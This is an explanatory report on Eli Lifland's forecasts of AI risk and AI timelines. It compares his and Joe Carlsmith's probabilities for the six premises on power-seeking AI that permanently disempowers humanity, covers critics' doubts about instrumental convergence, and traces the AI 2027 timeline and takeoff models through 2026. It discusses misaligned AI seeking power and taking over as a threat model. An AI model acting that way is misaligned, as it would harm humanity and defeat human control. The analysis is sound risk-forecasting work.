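The $375 figure is based on Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk, although Lifland's own estimate was much higher. Using the 35% he published two weeks later would cut the cost to about $107 a life, if a given sum still removed the same share of the risk. He based the 35% mainly on the 2021 report "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?" by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy.

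Carlsmith's argument concerns what he called APS systems. These are AI systems that outperform humans at tasks important for gaining power, make plans and act on them, and understand the world well enough for those plans to work against human opposition. He broke the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Lifland reviewed Carlsmith's report in a Google document and posted extracts on the EA Forum and LessWrong on 30 September 2022.

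| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
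| The power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 80% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | about 5% | about 30% |

Most of the sixfold gap between the two men's estimates comes from the difficulty of alignment and the chance that serious failures end in disempowerment. If Lifland had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would have been 8%. They agreed on the first premise and the last, so the gap does not come from a disagreement about dates. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to more than 10%, which reduced the gap to less than threefold.

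Lifland explained his reasoning in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book that applies the same six premises to the period up to 2100. On alignment, he thought controlling an agent much more capable than oneself was very hard, and compared it to a child having to hire an adult to run a company. He saw little promise in the methods then available. His best hope was that weaker AI systems could help with alignment research, but he didn't know how much they would help.

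Lifland argued that only an AI within a narrow range of ability could do a trillion dollars of damage and still be unable to disempower humanity. He allowed some chance that a disaster would be large enough to alarm people into acting, or that killing everyone would be very difficult. Carlsmith's lower figure is more plausible if such a disaster is likely and people respond to it well.

The six premises don't cover every route to disaster. For example, an AI developer might deploy a system that didn't even look attractive to deploy. Lifland therefore put the chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35% to 40%.

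### Avoiding disaster or reaching safety

Lifland's main complaint was that the report's structure pushes risk estimates down. It describes how a catastrophe would happen, but he thought forecasters should also consider how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. He compared this to a strategy board game, where a good player looks for positions from which winning is nearly assured. One such position might be an agreement among the main developers to slow down, with safe AI systems monitoring for dangerous ones while alignment research continues.

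He thought the choice of question matters because safety has to hold for every developer. Readers working through Carlsmith's premises tend to picture one or a few systems and ask whether they would take over. But even if the first developer is careful, a later one may not be. Given enough developers and enough time, some of the premises might deserve probabilities close to 100%, which people hesitate to give because such numbers look overconfident.

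Carlsmith replied that forecasting the chance of a near-ideal outcome would be too broad, because it would have to include the misuse of well-behaved AI, mediocre futures with no obvious disaster, and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that the report could say more about the need for a state in which nobody deploys AI that disempowers humanity. Lifland granted that the other risks lay outside the project, but answered that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes has to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

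Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, had raised a related objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He praised the report as clear and well reasoned, but thought it was backwards to treat catastrophe as the outcome that needs six things to happen. He thought survival required many things to go right, and that failure at any of them could be enough for catastrophe. His own estimate of the risk was above 77%.

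A forecaster who never goes above 90% on a single premise can't get a combined probability above 53% from six of them, however sure she is of the conclusion. The same habit distorts Soares's version in the other direction, because if survival needs six things to go right, she can't put the risk below 47%. So the objection is a good reason to distrust a product of six guesses, but it doesn't show that the true risk is higher.

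There is some evidence that the effect is real. In the comments on Carlsmith's collection of responses, *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Ben Garfinkel wrote that his probabilities for the premises multiplied to 0.4%, when he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He accepted that the structure might have biased his answer downward. Daniel Kokotajlo, now Lifland's colleague, gave probabilities that multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. When the forecasting company Good Judgment later put the report to 21 superforecasters, it asked them whether the product of their probabilities differed from their direct estimate.

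### Doubts about power-seeking

Estimates varied far more among the other reviewers than between Lifland and Carlsmith. The philosopher David Thorstad put the total at 0.00002%, largely because he gave the third premise, on alignment, only 0.1%. Replacing Lifland's 75% for that premise with Thorstad's 0.1% lowers Lifland's overall estimate from 30% to 0.04%.

Thorstad wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Garfinkel doubted the claim as Carlsmith stated it, and thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and David Wallace raised other doubts. Levinstein noted that humans, the only example of general intelligence we have, aren't especially power-seeking. Wallace suspected that nobody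 will build APS systems without also learning a good deal about how their goals work, which would make the third premise less likely.

Lifland's published reasons only partly answer these doubts. The comparison with a child hiring a chief executive explains why a capable agent that wants power would be hard to control, but it assumes that the applicants may want the wrong things. Levinstein still gave the third premise 65% and put the total at 12%, which suggests that the doubts needn't be fatal to the argument. A probability as low as 0.1% also needs a strong argument, and doubt about instrumental convergence alone doesn't provide one. Lifland said he could imagine ending up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought.

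### Samotsvety's forecasts and MacAskill's book

Lifland published his review of *What We Owe the Future* on Foxy Scout on 1 September 2022. In an endnote, MacAskill had put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at about 3%. Lifland first gave his own estimate as 40%, then corrected it to 35% after finding that he had multiplied the six probabilities incorrectly. Later that month he added a link to new forecasts by Samotsvety, his forecasting team. The last column below is the second divided by the first, and is approximate because the forecasts use slightly different definitions.

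| Forecast for 2100 | Transformative AI | Misaligned AI takeover | Takeover if transformative AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | about 33% | 3% | 9% |
| Samotsvety | 81% | 25% | 31% |
| Lifland | 80% | 35% | 44% |

MacAskill didn't state the 33% directly; Lifland worked it out from the endnote's probabilities for very fast economic growth and for takeover. The two men's takeover estimates differ twelvefold. Their disagreement about when the technology will arrive accounts for a factor of about 2.4, and their disagreement about how dangerous it will be once it exists accounts for a factor of about 4.8.

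Their takeover estimates differ twelvefold. Disagreement about dates accounts for a factor of about 2.4, and disagreement about the danger of the technology accounts for a factor of about 4.8.

Samotsvety's forecasts give Lifland's view some support. The team had invited members based on their forecasting scores and the quality of their comments, and he had expected them to be very sceptical of Carlsmith's report. Nearly all of them put the chance of disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or more, and many put it at 10% or more. But Lifland was a member and had discussed the report with the others, so their forecasts aren't an independent check on his view. He also warned against giving generalist forecasters too much weight compared with people with good judgement who had studied the subject for years.

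The review's other large disagreement was about stagnation, a long slowdown in economic growth. MacAskill put the chance of stagnation this century at 35% and Lifland put it at 5%, which was also the combined forecast of five Samotsvety members, including Lifland. Much of this difference follows from their views on AI, because an 80% chance of transformative AI leaves at most 20% for stagnation. The disagreement also affects whether speeding up AI seems desirable. MacAskill was unsure whether it would be good or bad, partly because it could prevent stagnation, whereas Lifland thought it would be bad.

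Lifland also worried that readers drawn in by the book would feel misled when they learned how many longtermists make AI their top priority. He preferred to give *The Precipice* to students who might work on these risks. MacAskill called the review an excellent example of constructive criticism but said he was too busy to respond in full.

In the comments, jtm agreed about openness but not about publishing so many numbers. jtm argued that readers fix on a speculative figure, repeat it and stop thinking about the question, and thought this had happened with Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe. Lifland had seen people take the table in his August post more seriously than he intended. He still wanted forecasters to publish their numbers, but also to say how easily the numbers might change and to ask others not to cite any that are too unstable.

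## How Lifland's AI timelines and takeoff forecasts moved (2022 to December 2026)

Lifland's predicted dates for advanced AI moved earlier between 2022 and April 2025, later during the rest of 2025, and earlier again in 2026. From 2025 on, he published these forecasts with colleagues on the AI 2027 website and the AI Futures Project's blog, not on Foxy Scout.

The milestones changed along with the dates. A superhuman coder can match what an AI company's whole programming staff could do if each programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. An Automated Coder (AC) is somewhat weaker, but good enough that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can also decide what to research as well as the best humans can, so the company no longer needs human researchers.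 Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), the project's working definition of AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date | Milestone | Lifland's forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2022 | Transformative AI | Median about 2060 | Starting point |
| July 2022 | Transformative AI | Median about 2050, 20% by 2036 | Surprising benchmark scores |
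| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median 2030 | First forecast for this milestone |
| April 2025 | AGI | Median 2031 | Published with AI 2027 |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | Somewhat later | Feedback on the model |
| December 2025 | AC | Median mid-2032, 10% by mid-2027, 90% by 2085 | Less help from AI before full coding automation, slower growth in compute |
| December 2025 | TED-AI | Median about 2035 | Same revision |
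| April 2026 | AC | Median mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | Median about 1.5 years earlier | Same update |
| August 2026 | AC and TED-AI | Slightly earlier (team summary) | New forecasting methods |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 (range across the team) | Same report |

The April 2026 update gives the December median for AC as early 2032, a few months before the date in the original post.

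### From a time horizon to a date

In 2022 Lifland adjusted his AI timeline by intuition after the surprises on MATH and MMLU. By 2025 he could extrapolate the trend in METR's measurements of AI time horizons, which are given in hours of human work. A forecaster can choose the time horizon at which AI could take over all of a company's coding, count the doublings needed to reach it, and multiply by the time each doubling takes.

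If today's horizon is 4 hours and full coding automation needs 2,000 hours, about a working year, the horizon must grow 500-fold, or double about nine times. That would take 49 months at 5.5 months per doubling, or 40 months at 4.5.

Nobody knows whether 2,000 hours is the right target. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his own requirement for AC from three years of work to one because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone moves his AC forecast about six months earlier.

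The doubling time may also change. Lifland and his colleagues favour superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. They argue that an AI able to beat humans at tasks of every length would have an unlimited time horizon, so the curve must eventually shoot upwards. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the nine doublings would take about 34 months instead of 49. The infinitely many doublings after that would take another 21 months in total.

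Slower growth in compute could instead lengthen the timeline. Training and experiments depend on chip production, investment and energy supplies, which may not keep growing at recent rates. If the last five of the nine doublings took eight months each, the total would rise from 49 months to 62. The models also have to account for AI speeding up AI research, which shortens the timeline again.

### The AI 2027 model and its critics

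AI 2027 came out in April 2025 with *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a separate forecast, written with FutureSearch, of when superhuman coders would arrive. With median settings, the simpler of its two methods gave January 2027 under superexponential growth and September 2028 under exponential growth. Lifland's personal median was later, 2030, because he expected the model to have flaws he hadn't found. His co-authors at FutureSearch (2025) expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the project's own forecasters did.

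A pseudonymous critic, titotal, went through the model in detail and objected particularly to the superexponential curve. In the example above, where the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the curve reaches infinity after 55 months whether AI can now do four-hour or four-second tasks. The current time horizon, which METR measures, has no effect on that date. An assumption with so much influence needs strong evidence, and titotal thought it had little.

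Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They agreed that titotal had found a few mistakes and some poor communication, promised to fix most of them, and paid a $500 bounty. They disagreed that the model was too rough to publish and did not think the criticisms overturned its main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, focused on the feedback from AI to AI research, arguing that even an engaged reader would not realise how much it dominated the results. One reader had guessed that this feedback would make superhuman coders arrive about 1.5 times sooner, moving a median forecast from 2031 to 2029.

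The project's next model supports much of what the critics said. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published on 31 December, moved the date for superhuman coders under median settings from January 2027 to December 2031. Lifland's team attributed about two of those five years to a smaller effect from automating AI research. In the old model, if AI doubled the research effort, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, even though discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. The old model also overestimated how much partly capable AI systems would help, and half of that overestimate came from a bug. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and counting the compute that experiments need added about another. The remaining year came from new parameter estimates.

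Lifland still held a weaker form of the conclusion he had defended against titotal. He put the chance of AC by mid-2027 at 10%, which is high enough to take seriously for an event of that size, but the original model had made it look much more likely.

### A modal year and a median

The argument over the scenario's title was partly about which year from its authors' forecasts a scenario should use. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028. In November 2025 the project explained in a note added to Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) that 2027 had been the authors' modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

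Around the time of publication, Lifland put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 20% to 25%, which is consistent with his median of 2031.

A reader raised a subtler problem with how the authors may have arrived at their mode. If they wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, the result would usually be too early. Suppose a project has four stages, each of which will most likely take three months but could take much longer. The most likely times add up to a year, but the most likely total is longer because at least one stage will probably overrun. This seems to me a better objection than the complaint about the title, since it applies even if readers know that 2027 was not a median.

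News reports about the December model then confused the two measures, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Lifland's own median for coding automation had moved by about two and a half years, from 2030 to mid-2032. That slightly understates his change of mind, because AC is an easier milestone than a superhuman coder. Comparing the new AC median with the old modal year of 2027 instead suggests a delay of more than five years.

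The press was right that Lifland had pushed his dates back substantially, since his AGI median had moved four years later. The project opened its December post by saying that the model's output had moved three to five years later, which readers could easily mistake for the change in the authors' views. To reduce the confusion, the project later replaced Lifland's settings with Kokotajlo's as the default on the model's website.

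### From coding to superintelligence

The December model covers takeoff as well as timelines. Once AI can do all the coding, a company can run experiments faster, but it still has limited computing power. Progress then depends more on what the project calls research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. AI reaches the SAR milestone when it matches the best human researcher at this too.

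If AI's research taste then improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last, even with no extra compute. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first took a month, an unlimited number would fit into about three and a third months. With Lifland's median settings in the December model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves, so if the first took a month, the tenth would take more than five. Growing compute still speeds up progress. The uncertainty is wide, though, and the doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

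The approach builds on the Full Takeoff Model by AI takeoff researcher Tom Davidson. That model estimated the compute needed for AGI by comparison with the human brain. It then split AI research into tasks and estimated how much more compute would be needed to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. It predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's original settings, and predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms. AI Futures Project kept the idea of feedback from automation but replaced the brain comparison with benchmark trends, arguing that better evidence now existed.

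Lifland's team also disagreed with a later analysis by Davidson and Houlden, which relied mainly on how much less compute AI systems had come to need for the same performance. Lifland's team thought research taste would be the main driver of any intelligence explosion, so they tried to measure its improvement directly. They had little data on it, and Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

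Lifland's median for the time from AC to superintelligence was about two years. He gave a 30% chance that it would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The model's probabilities were lower, at 26% and 43%. The model left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which Lifland thought could matter within a year.

Readers can't work out this interval by subtracting one median date from another. Consider three equally likely futures:

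- AC arrives in 2028 and superintelligence a year later, in 2029.
- AC arrives in 2032 and superintelligence six years later, in 2038.
- AC arrives in 2045 and superintelligence two years later, in 2047.

The median dates for AC and superintelligence are 2032 and 2038, six years apart, but the median takeoff is two years. Lifland's own forecasts have a similar mismatch. His December median for TED-AI is two and a half years after his median for AC, which is longer than his median time from AC to superintelligence, a harder milestone than TED-AI. These forecasts don't conflict, because the median dates for AC and TED-AI need not come from the same possible future.

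### Earlier dates again in 2026

Three months after the December model, Lifland moved his AC median from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the change mainly to time horizons. METR had revised its measurements, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic continued the fast trend that had begun in 2024. Lifland cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4.5 months.

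In the nine-doubling example, that change saves nine months, about half of the shift in his median. The new models' longer time horizons presumably account for some of the rest. The authors also mentioned the rapid growth of Anthropic's coding product, whose annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion nine months after release. They noted, but gave little weight to, the fact that some company researchers they respected still expected automated AI research even sooner. The AXRP interview appeared in August but was recorded before this update, so it gives the older forecasts.

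In July the AI Futures Project published AI 2040: Plan A, which Lifland wrote with five others. It sets out what they called the least bad plan they knew of, in which governments slow AI down and hold it at about the level of top human experts, and some of the largest benefits begin in the late 2030s. Unlike AI 2027, which described what they thought might happen, AI 2040 describes a policy they want, so its title doesn't mean that Lifland moved his forecast to 2040.

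The August update added two ways of forecasting AC that don't require choosing a time horizon. One extrapolates AI company revenue. The other, which the team preferred, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the team subtracts 1 and assumes the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months. The remainder must double about 4.2 times to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and puts AC around May 2028.

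The uplift estimates relied partly on surveys of Anthropic employees, whose reported median or average speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The surveys used different samples, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them. The team argued that a constant bias would affect the estimated growth rate less than the estimated level. All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which Kokotajlo found striking. I find the agreement less reassuring because the same people chose the settings for all three. They said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift parameters.

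Lifland still placed his own median later than the model's because of unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, and by August 2026 he thought it had been right. He made a smaller one this time because the new model was better tested.

AI Futures Project also clarified that its forecasts from August onward all assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, some of the authors had assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, while the project's supporting documents implied that they had allowed for a deliberate slowdown. The change makes the newer forecasts harder to compare with the earlier ones, and dates that don't depend on this assumption should be later if governments might intervene.

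A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noticed that Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians had not converged, even as the expected dates drew nearer. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. If two people who share a model and constantly discuss the evidence still disagree as much as before, most of the new evidence has not been relevant to their disagreement.

### The forecast for 2027

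On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all expected SAR in 2027 if nobody slowed development substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, had given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029.

The main reason was METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, which gives roughly the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland's team used. In the team's reconstruction of AI 2027, AI does not produce that speed-up until around April 2027.

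Lifland's team tried several methods. Keeping only the existing model's simulations that showed a 1.7-fold speed-up in November gave a median of February 2027 for SAR. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on how the team treated uncertainty in the settings. Extrapolating the uplift that employees reported gave mid-2028. The team warned that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

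Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings at first but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argued that AI's help with research might explain much less of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. He calculated that if experimental compute were at twice its usual trend, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more compute.

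He also doubted the employees' reports. To get an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.6, he had needed to assume that AI made each researcher seven times as fast. That would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implied an overall speed-up of only 1.10 to 1.12, though he expected the true figure to be somewhat higher. OpenAI's survey covered a different company and compared new AI with older AI instead of with no AI, so it may understate the effect at Anthropic.

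These objections most weaken the February 2027 date, which depends directly on the figure of 1.7. The straight-line extrapolation assumes only that the recent pace of progress will continue, whatever caused it. But if the cause was an unusual increase in experimental compute, Anthropic may not be able to sustain that pace. Outsiders have little evidence for settling this. Anthropic released the curve showing faster benchmark growth, but METR said the company had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful for judging the main conclusions.

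Tadepalli's other main objection is to the step from SAR to TED-AI. An AI could surpass humans at AI research and still lack the data it needs to match experts in other fields, and METR's report doesn't address that possibility. So the forecast of 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028 has less support than the forecast for SAR and depends heavily on the takeoff model.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the move towards earlier dates was right but had gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought anyone following what Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting should have changed their forecasts months earlier.
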